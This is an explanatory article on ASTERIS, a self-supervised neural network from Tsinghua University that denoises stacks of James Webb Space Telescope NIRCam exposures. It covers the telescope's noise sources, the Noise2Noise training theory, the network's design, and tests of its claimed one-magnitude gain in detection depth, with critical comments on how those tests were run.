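# ASTERIS on James Webb Space Telescope data: mid-infrared reach and record imaging depth

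## What limits how faint Webb can see?

ASTERIS is a neural network that removes noise from stacks of telescope images. Engineers and astronomers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built it and applied it mainly to images from the James Webb Space Telescope, the infrared observatory that NASA runs with the European and Canadian space agencies. Many galaxies in those images are too faint to stand out from the noise. Longer observations would reveal some of them, but Webb's observing time is scarce, so ASTERIS is meant to recover them from existing exposures.

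Guo, Zhang and colleagues described ASTERIS in *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising*, which *Science* published online on 19 February 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026), the three co-first authors are Yuduo Guo and Hao Zhang, postdoctoral researchers in the Department of Automation, and Mingyu Li, a doctoral student in astronomy. The corresponding authors are Qionghai Dai and Jiamin Wu from automation and Zheng Cai from astronomy. The paper gives the full name as Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising, while the university's announcement gives it as Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis.

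Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported on 20 February that ASTERIS extends Webb's coverage from visible light at about 500 nanometres to the mid-infrared at 5 micrometres, generates the deepest images of space ever produced, and identifies galaxies more than 13 billion light-years away (*Chinese scientists develop AI model to push deep-space exploration*, The Star, 2026). The abstract of the ASTERIS paper leads with a detection limit 1.0 magnitude fainter than before. The importance of that improvement depends on how hard it is to gain a magnitude by other means.

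Webb's near-infrared camera, NIRCam, covers wavelengths from about 0.6 to 5 micrometres, and its mid-infrared instrument, MIRI, covers about 5 to 28. The Webb data that Guo and colleagues used came only from NIRCam, so the 5 micrometres in the Xinhua story is the upper end of the near-infrared camera's range. NIRCam takes each picture through a filter named for its central wavelength. F115W, for example, is a wide filter centred at 1.15 micrometres.

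Infrared cameras suit the search for early galaxies because the expansion of the universe stretches the galaxies' light to longer wavelengths. Redshift, written z, measures this stretching, and each wavelength arrives 1 + z times longer than it was emitted. Ultraviolet light emitted at 0.12 micrometres by a galaxy at z = 9 therefore reaches Webb as infrared light at 1.2 micrometres. A higher redshift means the light left its galaxy earlier, and the "13 billion light-years" in the news story refers to how long the light has travelled.

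### Measuring faintness

Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects. In the AB system, which the ASTERIS paper uses, an object with flux F has the magnitude

m = −2.5 log₁₀(F / 3631 Jy),

where Jy stands for the jansky, a unit of flux. Five magnitudes make a factor of exactly 100 in light, so one magnitude makes a factor of 100^(1/5), or 2.512, which press reports round to 2.5. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye are near magnitude 6. A source at magnitude 31, close to the limit of the deepest Webb fields, sends ten billion times less light.

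Diffraction and small optical errors spread the light from a point source over many pixels in a characteristic shape called the point spread function (PSF). In the F115W images that Guo and colleagues used for their tests, a circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds encloses about 80% of a point source's light and covers about 38 of their 0.04-arcsecond pixels. To measure a faint source, an astronomer adds up the light inside such a circle and subtracts the sky, so the result includes the errors of all those pixels.

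The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is the source's measured light divided by σ, the typical random error of that measurement. Astronomers usually state an image's depth as the magnitude at which S/N equals 5, called the 5σ depth. The threshold is this high because an image has so many places where noise could pass for a source. One NIRCam pointing covers roughly 9 square arcminutes, enough for half a million circles of the size just described. If the noise followed a bell curve and the circles were independent of one another, about 700 of them would exceed 3σ by chance. At 5σ the expected number falls to about 0.15.

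### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from light itself, which arrives as separate photons. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Subtracting the average brightness of the sky does not remove this variation.

*How Dark the Sky* (Rigby, Lightsey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the Hubble Space Telescope. In one of Hubble's deepest near-infrared images, a 323,000-second exposure, a source of magnitude 29.1 contributed about 9,000 counts and the background about a million. The background noise was the square root of a million, or 1,000 counts, so the S/N could not exceed 9, however good the detector. Before launch, engineers expected NIRCam to reach the same S/N at a similar wavelength in 9,500 seconds, mainly because Webb has a much larger mirror.

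Most of the background light at NIRCam's wavelengths comes from dust between the planets, which reflects sunlight at short wavelengths and glows with its own heat at long ones. This zodiacal light is weakest near 3 micrometres. Dust in the Milky Way adds a fainter foreground. Webb also has no enclosing tube, so light from elsewhere in the sky scatters off its mirrors and support struts into the image. Rigby and colleagues calculated that without this stray light, deep exposures between 1 and 4 micrometres could be up to 30 to 40% shorter. Pointing away from the planes of the solar system and the Galaxy reduces the dust background but doesn't eliminate it.

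Heat from the telescope itself is a source of noise for Webb in general but matters little for ASTERIS, although the university's announcement also lists it as part of the "fog" of noise. The mirrors, at 35 to 55 kelvin, glow mostly at wavelengths beyond 20 micrometres. *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022) reports that astronomical background, rather than stray light or the observatory's own glow, sets the limit at all wavelengths below 12.5 micrometres. NIRCam observes at wavelengths well within that range.

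The detector adds another kind of error, which has a pattern. NIRCam reads out its pixels one after another, through four amplifiers that each serve a quarter of the detector. The electronics drift slowly during readout, so pixels read close together in time share part of the same error. Engineers call this 1/f noise because its power grows toward low frequencies. *JWST Noise Floor I* (2020) found significant pixel-to-pixel correlations in its power spectrum. In an image, these correlations appear as horizontal stripes in four bands, one for each amplifier, and vertical stripes that run across the whole image.

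Astronomers remove most of the striping in software. *CEERS Epoch 1 NIRCam Imaging* (2022), which the ASTERIS team drew on for its own data reduction, masks the galaxies and subtracts the median of each row within each amplifier, then the median of each column. In *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5* (2026), Johnson, Robertson and colleagues instead fit more than 10,000 parameters to every exposure, but they call their model an approximation because the real noise fluctuates at many frequencies at once. A large galaxy that hides much of an amplifier's row can also distort the fit. Some striping can therefore remain after correction. *Mature but Still Growing* (2026) compared its own correction with that of the standard Webb pipeline and found that the pipeline left a pattern too strong to neglect.

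Johnson and colleagues list several other artefacts in the same camera. Scattered light forms faint "wisps" on some detectors. Charge trapped during one observation leaks out in the next, and their first exposures carried an afterglow from the Orion Nebula, which Webb had observed just before. Crosstalk between amplifiers copies a small fraction of a bright galaxy's signal, between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth, to another part of the detector. This ghost is 10 to 12.5 magnitudes fainter than the galaxy, so a galaxy of magnitude 20 can leave one of magnitude 30 to 32.5. Their deepest images contained such ghosts, close to the detection limit, before they corrected for the effect.

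Guo and colleagues cleaned their data before passing it to the ASTERIS network, which therefore deals only with the noise that remains. They subtracted the 1/f noise amplifier by amplifier and treated the scattered light. They also discarded 27 exposures with pronounced scattered light or wave-like artefacts from the field where they later searched for distant galaxies.

### What averaging can do

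A deep image combines many exposures, and the telescope dithers, or shifts its pointing slightly, between them. A bad pixel or a wisp stays in the same place on the detector, so it spoils a different patch of sky each time. The JADES survey typically exposed for 900 to 1,375 seconds at a time and used at least six dither positions for nearly every pointing. Software then co-adds the exposures: it aligns them, compares each pixel with the median of its counterparts, discards outliers such as cosmic-ray hits, and averages the rest. Johnson and colleagues found that the standard rejection settings sometimes discarded the centres of real stars. A gentler rule made bright compact sources up to 0.1 magnitude brighter in the worst-affected filters.

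The gain from averaging follows from how random errors add. Suppose that M exposures each record the same signal s with an independent error of typical size σ. The signals add up to Ms. The errors are as often positive as negative and partly cancel, so their squares add, and the total error is √(Mσ²), or √M σ. Dividing one by the other gives

S/N = Ms / (√M σ) = √M × (s/σ).

Four exposures double the S/N of one, and a hundred multiply it by ten.

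When the background dominates, S/N is proportional to F√t for a source of flux F and a total exposure time t. A source one magnitude fainter has a flux 2.512 times smaller, so keeping its S/N at 5 takes 2.512², or about 6.3, times as long. Guo and colleagues give an example from Webb's exposure-time calculator, in which pushing the 5σ depth in F115W from magnitude 31 to 32 would lengthen the observation from 4 days to about a month. This agrees with the 25 days that the simple rule gives. By the same rule, reaching magnitude 33 would take more than five months.

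Hence the interest in a software gain of one magnitude. If it holds in full, eight exposures do the work of about 50.

The √M rule has conditions, however. It requires every exposure to be equally noisy and the errors to be independent from one exposure to the next. Suppose instead that any two exposures share a small part of their error, with a correlation ρ between them. The error of the average is then

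σ × √([1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M),

which no longer shrinks toward zero as M grows but levels off at σ√ρ. Take ρ = 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, and the 168 exposures that Webb took through F115W in GLIMPSE, a very deep NIRCam survey of one galaxy-cluster field. Independent errors would let the average improve the S/N of a single exposure 13-fold. With a correlation of just 1%, the improvement is a little under 8-fold, a loss of half a magnitude, and no number of further exposures could raise it past 10. Flat-field errors, residual scattered light and slowly fading afterglows can all produce shared errors of this kind, above all where the dithers are small.

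When neighbouring pixels have correlated errors, as they do in stripes, the errors of the 38 pixels in a measuring circle cancel less well than independent errors would. Averaging M exposures still reduces the stripes by a factor of √M if those in one exposure are unrelated to those in the next. But an average correlation of 5% among the 38 pixels makes the true error of their sum about 1.7 times the estimate based on the scatter of single pixels, so an apparent 5σ detection is really about 3σ. Combining the exposures can also introduce correlations. The long-wavelength detectors of NIRCam have pixels about 0.06 arcseconds wide, and Guo and colleagues resampled their images to 0.04 arcseconds, which spreads each detector pixel's error over several pixels of the final grid. Astronomers therefore often measure the noise directly, by placing many circles on empty sky and recording how much their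 totals scatter, and Guo and colleagues did this for their distant galaxies.

Guo and colleagues try to make use of these correlations. Errors shared by neighbouring pixels or successive exposures are partly predictable, but a plain average doesn't take advantage of that. Blurring the image slightly would exploit some of the similarity between neighbours, but it would reduce resolution. ASTERIS processes eight exposures together and learns from real data which patterns are noise.

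The possible gain from this approach is hard to predict. Johnson and colleagues report that background noise dominates most of their exposures, and the photon scatter of a smooth sky has no pattern to learn. Removing stripes and other shared errors would do little to reduce that scatter. A gain equivalent to 6.3 times the exposure time therefore probably depends partly on knowledge of what faint sources look like. Guo and colleagues write that the network relies on statistical expectations from its training images as well as on the eight exposures it is given.

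## How does ASTERIS turn several exposures into one cleaner image?

ASTERIS learns to remove noise using only noisy exposures. Denoising networks usually learn from pairs of pictures, one noisy and one clean. The network estimates the clean picture from the noisy one, and a training program adjusts the network's internal settings, or parameters, to bring the estimate closer. Nobody has clean pictures of the faintest galaxies. Astronomers can simulate them or pair short exposures with long ones, but Guo and colleagues object that simulated data differ too much from real data and that observing time for long exposures is scarce.

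### Why a noisy target is enough

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, showed that a second noisy picture of the same scene can replace the clean one. Suppose that two exposures record the same pixel, whose true brightness is s, as

y₁ = s + n₁ and y₂ = s + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are errors. The network f receives the first exposure and has to predict the second. Training minimises the average squared difference between prediction and target. Substituting s + n₂ for y₂ splits this average into three parts:

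E[(f(y₁) − y₂)²] = E[(f(y₁) − s)²] − 2E[(f(y₁) − s)n₂] + E[n₂²].

E is the average over many examples. The last part is the target's own noise, which no choice of f can change. The middle part is zero if the target's error averages to zero and is independent of both the scene and the first exposure, because positive and negative values of n₂ then cancel. Training can therefore reduce only E[(f(y₁) − s)²], the error measured against the true brightness, even though the true brightness is never used in training.

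A similar expansion gives the best possible output. Many different scenes could have produced a given input, and m is the average of s over all of them, each weighted by its probability. If the network outputs the value z, its expected squared error is

E[(z − s)² | y₁] = (z − m)² + Var(s | y₁).

The second term, the variance of s for that input, does not depend on z, so the error is smallest when z = m. The ideal network therefore outputs the average signal for that input.

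Suppose an exposure contains a faint bump, and one in five such bumps in the training data comes from a real source of brightness 10, while the other four are noise with a true brightness of 0. The best output is then the average, 2. A well-trained network therefore dims a source that can't be told apart from noise, by an amount that depends on how common such sources were in its training images. Lehtinen and colleagues describe the same averaging as a known cause of blur, because when an edge could lie in several places, the network draws it faintly in all of them.

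In their experiments, training on noisy targets barely reduced image quality. With artificial bell-curve noise, a network trained on clean targets averaged 31.63 decibels over three standard sets of photographs, and the same network trained on noisy targets averaged 31.61, a difference of about half a percent in squared error. They then blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels shared much of their error, as they do in Webb's stripes. Training took longer, but the final quality stayed within 0.1 decibels.

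The method therefore tolerates correlated errors within one exposure, but not errors shared by the input and the target. If both exposures contain the same error c, the middle term above no longer vanishes and the best output becomes the average of s + c, so the network learns to keep the error as if it were part of the sky. ASTERIS can in principle learn to remove stripes that change from one exposure to the next, but it would treat a flat-field error that falls on the same patch of sky in every exposure as a source. Dithering the telescope reduces such shared errors. According to the paper's abstract, ASTERIS learns noise that is correlated between exposures as well as between pixels. By this argument, correlation between exposures helps only if it does not also connect the inputs to the targets.

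### Earlier versions for microscopes

*Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) notes that taking two aligned noisy pictures of the same scene is often impractical or costly in biomedical imaging. But the Tsinghua group found a way to get such pairs from films of living tissue, which are noisy because bright light harms the cells. The group's program DeepCAD used some frames of a film as inputs and the adjacent frames as targets, so the noisy film supplied its own training data. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised training.

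Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time denoising enables high-sensitivity fluorescence time-lapse imaging*, presented a faster successor, DeepCAD-RT. They cut the network from 16.3 million parameters to 1.0 million without losing performance. Like ASTERIS, DeepCAD-RT uses a three-dimensional network that processes many frames together, and its training combines squared and absolute errors. The method assumes that adjacent frames show nearly the same signal. The assumption fails when cells change faster than the microscope records them, but it holds almost perfectly for distant galaxies, which do not visibly change between exposures.

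A second microscope program, SRDTrans, takes its inputs and targets from neighbouring pixels instead of successive frames. It also replaces the group's usual network with a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to relate distant parts of an image. In *Spatial redundancy transformer for self-supervised fluorescence image denoising*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that changing the network alone improved the result on simulated films by about 2 decibels, reducing the squared error by nearly 40%. Jiamin Wu and Qionghai Dai of the ASTERIS team worked on both microscope projects and continued this research in *Leveraging spatial-angular redundancy for self-supervised denoising of 3D fluorescence imaging* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

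### Preparing the exposures

ASTERIS starts after the usual calibration and cleaning of the data. Software matches the sources in each exposure to a published catalogue and resamples all the exposures onto a common grid, so that a given pixel shows the same point on the sky in every exposure. Together, the exposures form a three-dimensional array, with two axes for position on the sky and a third for exposure number. Guo and colleagues call the third axis temporal, which is why their title includes the word "spatiotemporal".

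The program then splits the block by brightness. It computes the standard deviation σ of the pixel values across all the exposures and puts every value above 3σ into a bright part. The rest forms the faint part, and Guo and colleagues used only this part to train the network. The bright part bypasses the network, and ASTERIS combines it by taking the median of the exposures. This suppresses cosmic-ray hits because a hit normally affects only one exposure at a given place. With eight values and bell-curve errors, a median is about 16% noisier than a mean, but this hardly matters for pixels so far above the noise.

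The threshold applies to single pixels in single exposures, so the faint part also contains many sources that ordinary co-addition would reveal. A pixel at just under 3σ in each of eight exposures reaches nearly 8.5σ (3 × √8) in their average. When the team added artificial sources to real images for its tests, only those of about magnitude 30 or brighter had pixels above the threshold.

The split addresses the enormous range of brightness in an astronomical image. Squared error gives disproportionate weight to large errors. A 1% error in a pixel at 1,000σ is an error of 10σ, which counts as much as 1σ errors in a hundred faint pixels. Without the split, training would mostly reduce errors in bright sources, which need denoising least.

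Guo and colleagues tested the 3σ split by counting how many artificial sources their detection software recovered. They measured completeness, the fraction of real sources that the software detects, and purity, the fraction of its detections that are real. Without any split, both fell sharply. They also tried replacing the split with a training error suited to photon counts, which gives less weight to a given error in a brighter pixel, or with errors weighted directly by brightness. Both alternatives did better than no split, but neither matched the 3σ split.

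Thresholds of 2σ and 5σ also did worse than 3σ. At 2σ, more outliers remained in the finished image, mainly because too many pixels around bright sources bypassed the network. If the noise follows a bell curve, it alone pushes about one empty pixel in 44 above 2σ, compared with one in 740 above 3σ. At 5σ, the purity was slightly lower.

Cutting off the highest values conflicts slightly with the condition that errors average to zero. Lehtinen and colleagues warn that saturated pixels cause the same problem, since removing one end of a distribution shifts its average. For empty sky, clipping at 3σ shifts the average by only about 0.004σ. For a pixel whose true level is 2σ in every exposure, the shift would be about 0.3σ if the clipped values were simply discarded. The bias therefore affects sources near the clipping threshold more than the very faintest ones. Guo and colleagues found no systematic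 error in the brightness of their artificial sources, so any effect on the final measurements appears to be small.

The last step of preparation puts all the data on a common scale. From each value X in the faint part, ASTERIS subtracts the median μ of the images and divides the result by their standard deviation:

Z = (X − μ) / σ.

A normalized value of 2 means two standard deviations above the typical sky in any filter or observing programme, so one network can learn from exposures of different lengths taken through different filters.

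### Training on sixteen exposures

Each ASTERIS training example needs 16 exposures of the same patch of sky, eight as inputs and eight as targets. There are 12,870 ways to split 16 exposures like this, and the team drew a new set of inputs before every pass through the data.

An experiment by Lehtinen and colleagues suggests that this reshuffling is useful because a network gains from seeing many combinations of noise. They compared ways of training a network on a fixed total of 2,000 noisy pictures. In the conventional arrangement, they took 20 pictures of each of 100 scenes and trained the network to predict the average of 19 from the remaining one. The network did clearly better when they used the same pictures but trained it to predict each one from every other picture of the same scene. It did better still with two pictures of each of 1,000 scenes, so seeing more scenes helped even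 more than seeing more combinations of noise.

The training exposures for ASTERIS came from four Webb programmes: GLIMPSE (3293), two programmes covering the JADES Origins Field (1210 and 3215), and a survey of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field through medium-width filters (1963). Guo and colleagues held images from some of NIRCam's detectors out of training for the three GLIMPSE filters they used in tests. They reserved a fifth programme, 4111, entirely for testing because most of its filters had only eight exposures.

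The team later searched for distant galaxies in the JADES Origins Field, where the network had trained. The network received no list of galaxies there, and its targets were ordinary noisy exposures. The risk is overfitting, in which a network memorises its training patches of sky and reproduces the average of its target exposures, including their remaining noise. Li, Li and colleagues report that overfitting was a serious problem for the original DeepCAD, and that a smaller network and more varied training data fixed it. For ASTERIS, the team relied on redrawing the exposures and on randomly rotating and flipping each patch.

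### Two kinds of error

To measure the network's mistakes, Guo and colleagues combined two quantities. For each set of eight inputs the network produces eight cleaned frames, O₁ to O₈, which the training program compares with the targets Y₁ to Y₈. The first quantity, the average loss, is the squared difference between the two averages:

L_avg = [(1/8) Σ Oᵢ − (1/8) Σ Yᵢ]².

The second, the frame loss, is the mean absolute difference between individual frames:

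L_frame = (1/8) Σ |Oᵢ − Yᵢ|.

Both are also summed over all the pixels in the patch. Training minimises

L = L_avg + k L_frame, with k = 0.125.

The paper's formulas use X, its symbol for the input exposures, in place of O. However, its overview figure shows that the comparison involves the network's output. It must, because comparing the inputs with the targets would leave the training program nothing to adjust.

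The average loss favours completeness. An average of eight targets has about 2.8 times less noise than a single target, so a faint source makes up a larger share of what the network has to predict. Minimising squared error also trains the network to predict the mean, as derived above, and the mean retains some of a source's light even when it is uncertain that the source exists.

Training with absolute error leads to the median instead. Lehtinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with photographs covered in random lettering. A network trained with squared error shifted the picture toward the average colour of the letters, while one trained with absolute error recovered the original, as long as the letters covered less than half of the pixels. Leftover cosmic-ray hits and bad pixels affect a stack of exposures in a similar way. One value of 3σ among seven ordinary ones raises the mean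 of the eight by 0.375σ, slightly more than the normal random error of that mean, but barely moves the median.

The frame loss also applies to each frame separately. With the average loss alone, the network could leave errors in individual frames as long as they cancelled in the average. Guo and colleagues credit the frame loss with suppressing false fluctuations in single exposures, thereby raising purity. For ordinary symmetric noise much stronger than the signal, the mean and the median are nearly equal, so the two losses should differ mostly in how they treat outliers.

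The team trained further networks with k set to zero, a tenth of its normal value and ten times its normal value, and one with the frame loss alone. It compared them by their F-score, which combines completeness C and purity P as 2CP/(C + P) and is high only when both are high. The score changed little between 0.1 and 10 times the normal k, and every network in that range did better than those trained with either loss alone. Combining the losses therefore matters more than their exact weighting. This is reassuring because the team tuned k and the clipping threshold with the same kind of artificial-source test that it used to measure the overall gain, and a result that depended on one precise value of k would be less likely to carry over to other data.

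### Inside the network

The network is a three-dimensional version of the U-Net, a common design for processing images. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the block of exposures in stages, extracting more features at each one. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result to the original size. Direct links between matching stages of the two halves carry across fine detail that the shrinking would otherwise remove.

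A U-Net relies mainly on convolution, which computes each new value from a small neighbourhood of old ones. In ASTERIS the neighbourhood is 3 × 3 × 3, covering adjacent pixels in adjacent exposures. Convolution suits small sources because it treats a galaxy the same way wherever it appears. It handles patterns such as stripes less well, because their pixels resemble others far away in the same row, and information about distant pixels has to pass through many layers. Li, Hu and colleagues also found that, on their microscope images, convolutional networks learned the broad structures first and tended to smooth away sharp detail.

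Attention addresses the distance problem by relating all parts of the block to one another. In its basic form, it compares every position with every other, which would take about 17 billion comparisons for a training block of 8 × 128 × 128 pixels (131,072 positions). ASTERIS uses a form that needs less computation, taken from Restormer, a 2022 image-restoration network. Restormer compares feature maps, the intermediate images in which a network marks patterns such as edges. It calculates how closely each pair of maps agrees over the whole image and mixes the maps accordingly. Each output pixel then depends on the entire block, while the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the block's size.

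After each attention step, another module strengthens the useful features and weakens the rest. A final attention block near the output gathers information across both the sky and the exposures. Guo and colleagues combined convolution and attention because the sky background has extended structure and outshines the faint sources they wanted to recover.

The 2-decibel gain in SRDTrans came from simulated microscope films, and Guo and colleagues report no test of ASTERIS without attention, so it is uncertain how much attention contributes to ASTERIS. Their main comparison shows that attention alone is not enough to match ASTERIS. They gave a Noise2Noise network the same Restormer-style design but only the co-added image, and ASTERIS detected considerably fainter sources. They attribute the difference to the use of separate exposures.

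Statistical theory limits that advantage. If the errors follow a bell curve, have the same pattern of correlations in every exposure and are independent between exposures, the average of eight exposures contains all their information about an unchanging source, so a perfect denoiser would do equally well with the average alone. Separate exposures help where these conditions fail, for example where one exposure has a leftover cosmic-ray hit, a bad pixel or a patch of scattered light that the others lack. Real data contain many such flaws, even after cleaning. Some of the advantage over the Noise2Noise network could also come from the combined loss or from the 3σ split, which made a large difference in the team's tests.

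### Running it

NIRCam has two kinds of detector, one for wavelengths below 2.5 micrometres and one for longer wavelengths. Their noise differs, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate network for each. Images from the ground-based Subaru telescope required another. Li, Hu and colleagues likewise recommend training a new network whenever the instrument settings or the type of sample change.

The training data consisted of 60,000 pairs of blocks, each with eight exposures of 128 × 128 pixels, or about 5 arcseconds on a side. The program adjusted the parameters after every 12 pairs, or 5,000 times per pass through the data. Ten passes were enough, and they took about 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each.

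Once trained, the network needs no targets. ASTERIS splits and normalises eight new exposures as before, cuts them into overlapping or adjoining patches that fit into memory, and passes the faint part through the network. It then reverses the normalisation and adds the bright part back. This produces a single image that astronomers can search for sources with their usual software. The team drew brightness profiles across the boundary between the faint and bright parts and found no jump.

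An image of 1,650 × 1,650 pixels, a little over one square arcminute, takes 18.1 seconds on the same four processors. At that rate, processing the whole JADES Origins Field in all 14 filters would take about half an hour, whereas gaining the same depth by observing longer would take weeks of telescope time.

### Fewer or more than eight exposures

The network requires an even number of exposures. Guo and colleagues chose eight because deep Webb surveys usually take about that many and because using more would require more memory. For wider surveys with fewer exposures, they trained a version that takes four. It improved the detection limit by 0.7 magnitude at 90% completeness, compared with 1.0 magnitude for the eight-exposure version. These gains are equivalent to about 3.6 and 6.3 times as much observing time, respectively. The team attributes the smaller gain to four exposures containing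 less information.

Deep fields usually have more than eight exposures. The JADES Origins Field, for example, has between 12 and 60 per filter. Astronomers can sort the exposures into eight groups, co-add each group and give the eight results to ASTERIS. With 24 exposures, each group contains three. The team also tried numbers that don't divide evenly, using 21 exposures with the eight-input version and seven with the four-input version. It recommends making the groups as equal in depth as possible.

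Each exposure must belong to only one group, so that the errors of the eight inputs stay independent. Copying exposures to reach eight inputs breaks this rule and produced false sources when the team tried it.

Grouping also changes which pixels the network processes. The team split all 168 GLIMPSE exposures into eight groups of 21 and averaged each group, which made the random noise about 4.6 times lower than in a single exposure and lowered the 3σ threshold by the same factor. Many pixels that would count as faint in a single exposure therefore went into the bright part and bypassed the network, which processed only fainter light.

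## How much fainter does it see in tests?

Tsinghua University announced that ASTERIS increases Webb's detection depth by 1.0 magnitude. That figure comes from a test in which Guo and colleagues added faint artificial points of light to real Webb images and counted how many their software recovered. In a second test, they ran ASTERIS on eight exposures of a crowded field and compared the result with a much deeper image of the same field. The first test is more precise because the team knew every source's position and brightness, but the second covers real galaxies, which overlap and have irregular shapes.

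### Planting artificial sources

The first test used images from the GLIMPSE survey, which took 168 exposures of 837.5 seconds each through the F115W filter. The team chose a patch from one NIRCam detector, 128 × 128 pixels (5.12 arcseconds on a side), in which its software had found no sources. It drew eight exposures at random, added 25 artificial point sources to the patch and ran each denoising method on the result. It did this 2,000 times, adding 50,000 sources in total.

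Such tests often use point sources, whose light has the shape of the telescope's PSF. The team calculated the PSF with a program that models Webb's optics. The sources' magnitudes ranged from 27.5 to 31.5, and faint sources outnumbered bright ones in the proportions the team had measured in the JADES Origins Field.

The team then searched every finished image with Source Extractor, a standard program for finding sources, using the same settings each time. The program flagged a source wherever at least eight touching pixels rose more than 0.5σ above the background. The team set this threshold low to recover as many faint sources as possible. A detection counted as correct if it lay within one pixel of a planted source, and as false otherwise.

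Completeness and purity summarise the result:

C = correct detections / planted sources

P = correct detections / all detections.

Suppose that a patch contains 100 planted sources and the search reports 96 detections, of which 80 are correct and 16 false. The completeness is 80/100, or 80%, and the purity is 80/96, or 83%. The F-score, which combines the two, is then 0.82. (The supplement to the ASTERIS paper puts false detections in the numerator of purity, evidently by mistake, since a perfect search would then score zero. The main text has the usual definition.)

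Guo and colleagues also measured S/N in circles with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds. ASTERIS scored highest, followed by Noise2Noise and then co-addition. But S/N can be misleading for a denoised image. A program that set every pixel below 3σ to zero would leave a perfectly smooth background and give the remaining sources a very high S/N, without revealing any new ones. Completeness and purity avoid this problem because they are based on counts of sources.

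The team calculated both fractions at each magnitude and found where they fell to 90%. The table gives the resulting gains, in magnitudes, over co-addition of the same eight exposures. The last two Noise2Noise entries are derived by subtraction, using the reported differences between the methods.

| Level reached | Noise2Noise | ASTERIS |
|---|---|---|
| 90% completeness | 0.1 | about 1.0 |
| 90% purity | more than 0.5 | more than 1.5 |
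| F-score of 0.9 | about 0.3 | about 1.7 |

The headline result is based on the completeness gain, which is equivalent to observing for 6.3 times as long. By the same rule, the F-score gain would be equivalent to observing for 23 times as long, but that conversion is doubtful because the F-score depends heavily on how many false detections the search settings allow.

A threshold of 0.5σ lets through many false detections. If the noise follows a bell curve, 31% of empty pixels exceed 0.5σ, or about 5,000 in the test patch. Each pixel has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and on average two or three of them will also be above the threshold. Groups of eight touching pixels therefore often form by chance in an ordinary co-added image. An astronomer searching that image for faint galaxies would raise the threshold, losing some real sources but far more false ones. When the team later searched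 the JADES Origins Field, it used 1.3σ. A fairer comparison would give each method its best threshold, for example by setting every method to 90% purity and then comparing completeness. Guo and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so the purity and F-score gains are weaker evidence of ASTERIS's performance than the completeness gain is.

Purity also depends on how densely packed the sources are. The team planted about one source per square arcsecond. At 90% purity, a search finds nine real sources for every false one. With half as many real sources and the same noise, it would find 4.5 for every false one, and purity would drop to 82%.

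### How varied was the test?

Each of the test's 2,000 backgrounds uses eight of the same 168 exposures of one patch of sky, so each exposure appears in about 95 backgrounds. Only 21 sets of eight can be drawn from 168 exposures without reusing any, although Guo and colleagues describe the backgrounds as statistically independent.

This matters little for completeness, since the team planted the sources anew in every background and the gain is large, but it matters more for rare false detections. The patch has room for about 430 measuring circles of the size described earlier, so 21 independent sets provide about 9,000 independent places where noise could look like a source. A type of false source that occurs once in 9,000 places might not appear in the test, but a single NIRCam pointing has room for half a million circles and would contain about 55 such false sources. The 2,000 backgrounds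 also contain none of the flaws that are missing from this patch, such as scattered light around a bright star.

The team repeated the test in a larger and busier GLIMPSE field, with the bright sources masked, and found similar gains. It also fed the eight exposures to the network in five other orders. The numbers of correct and false detections were almost identical, as they should be, because the order carries no information about the sky.

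The test patch came from detector A3. The team had kept that detector's GLIMPSE exposures through F115W out of training, but the training set included its GLIMPSE exposures through other filters, such as F090W and F150W, and its F115W exposures of the JADES Origins Field. The network may therefore have learned some of the detector's characteristics, as it would in normal use, but it could not have learned the planted sources because they did not exist during training.

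### The other methods

Besides co-addition and Noise2Noise, the comparison included four established methods:

- Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The team used a bell-shaped kernel with a standard deviation of one pixel.
- BM3D, which gathers similar-looking patches from across an image and filters them as a group.
- BM4D, an extension of BM3D to three-dimensional data, which the team applied to the whole stack of eight exposures.
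- Neighbor2Neighbor, a self-supervised network that takes its training pairs from neighbouring pixels of a single noisy image.

The team ran Noise2Noise both on the co-added image and on each exposure before co-addition. ASTERIS left less noise than the existing methods and recovered more of the planted sources.

The comparison shows that ASTERIS outperforms several general-purpose denoisers, but not that it outperforms every specialised one. BM4D was the only competitor that processed all eight exposures together, and it is not a neural network. Guo and colleagues cite two networks that combine a burst of photographs into one clean picture, but did not test them. Such networks normally need clean pictures for training. Guo and colleagues also did not test a self-supervised method made for astronomy, which they cite. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Astronomical image denoising by self-supervised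 deep learning and restoration processes*, applied that method to Hubble images of galaxies and made faint structures much clearer.

### Real sources in a crowded field

For the second test, the team used a crowded part of the GLIMPSE field near a bright source, where uneven background light makes faint galaxies hard to find. They co-added all 168 exposures (39 hours of data), and Source Extractor found 168 sources in the combined image, coincidentally the same number. The team treated these as the true sources and tested how many could be recovered from eight exposures (1.9 hours).

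Co-addition of the eight exposures recovered 50 of the 168 sources (30%), while ASTERIS recovered 93 (55%). The version that *Science* first released gives slightly different counts, 97 out of 169 (57%). The brightness of the recovered sources agreed between the two images.

These counts allow a rough check on the gain of one magnitude. The deep image has 21 times the exposure time of the eight-exposure image, so it should reach about 1.65 magnitudes deeper if its noise fell with the square root of the time. Over that range the number of sources rose from 50 to 168, roughly doubling with each magnitude. At that rate, an increase from 50 to 93 corresponds to a gain of about 0.85 magnitude. The gain is thus nearly the same for real galaxies in a difficult field as for isolated artificial points in an empty one, which is good evidence that the improvement over plain co-addition is not limited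 to artificial sources.

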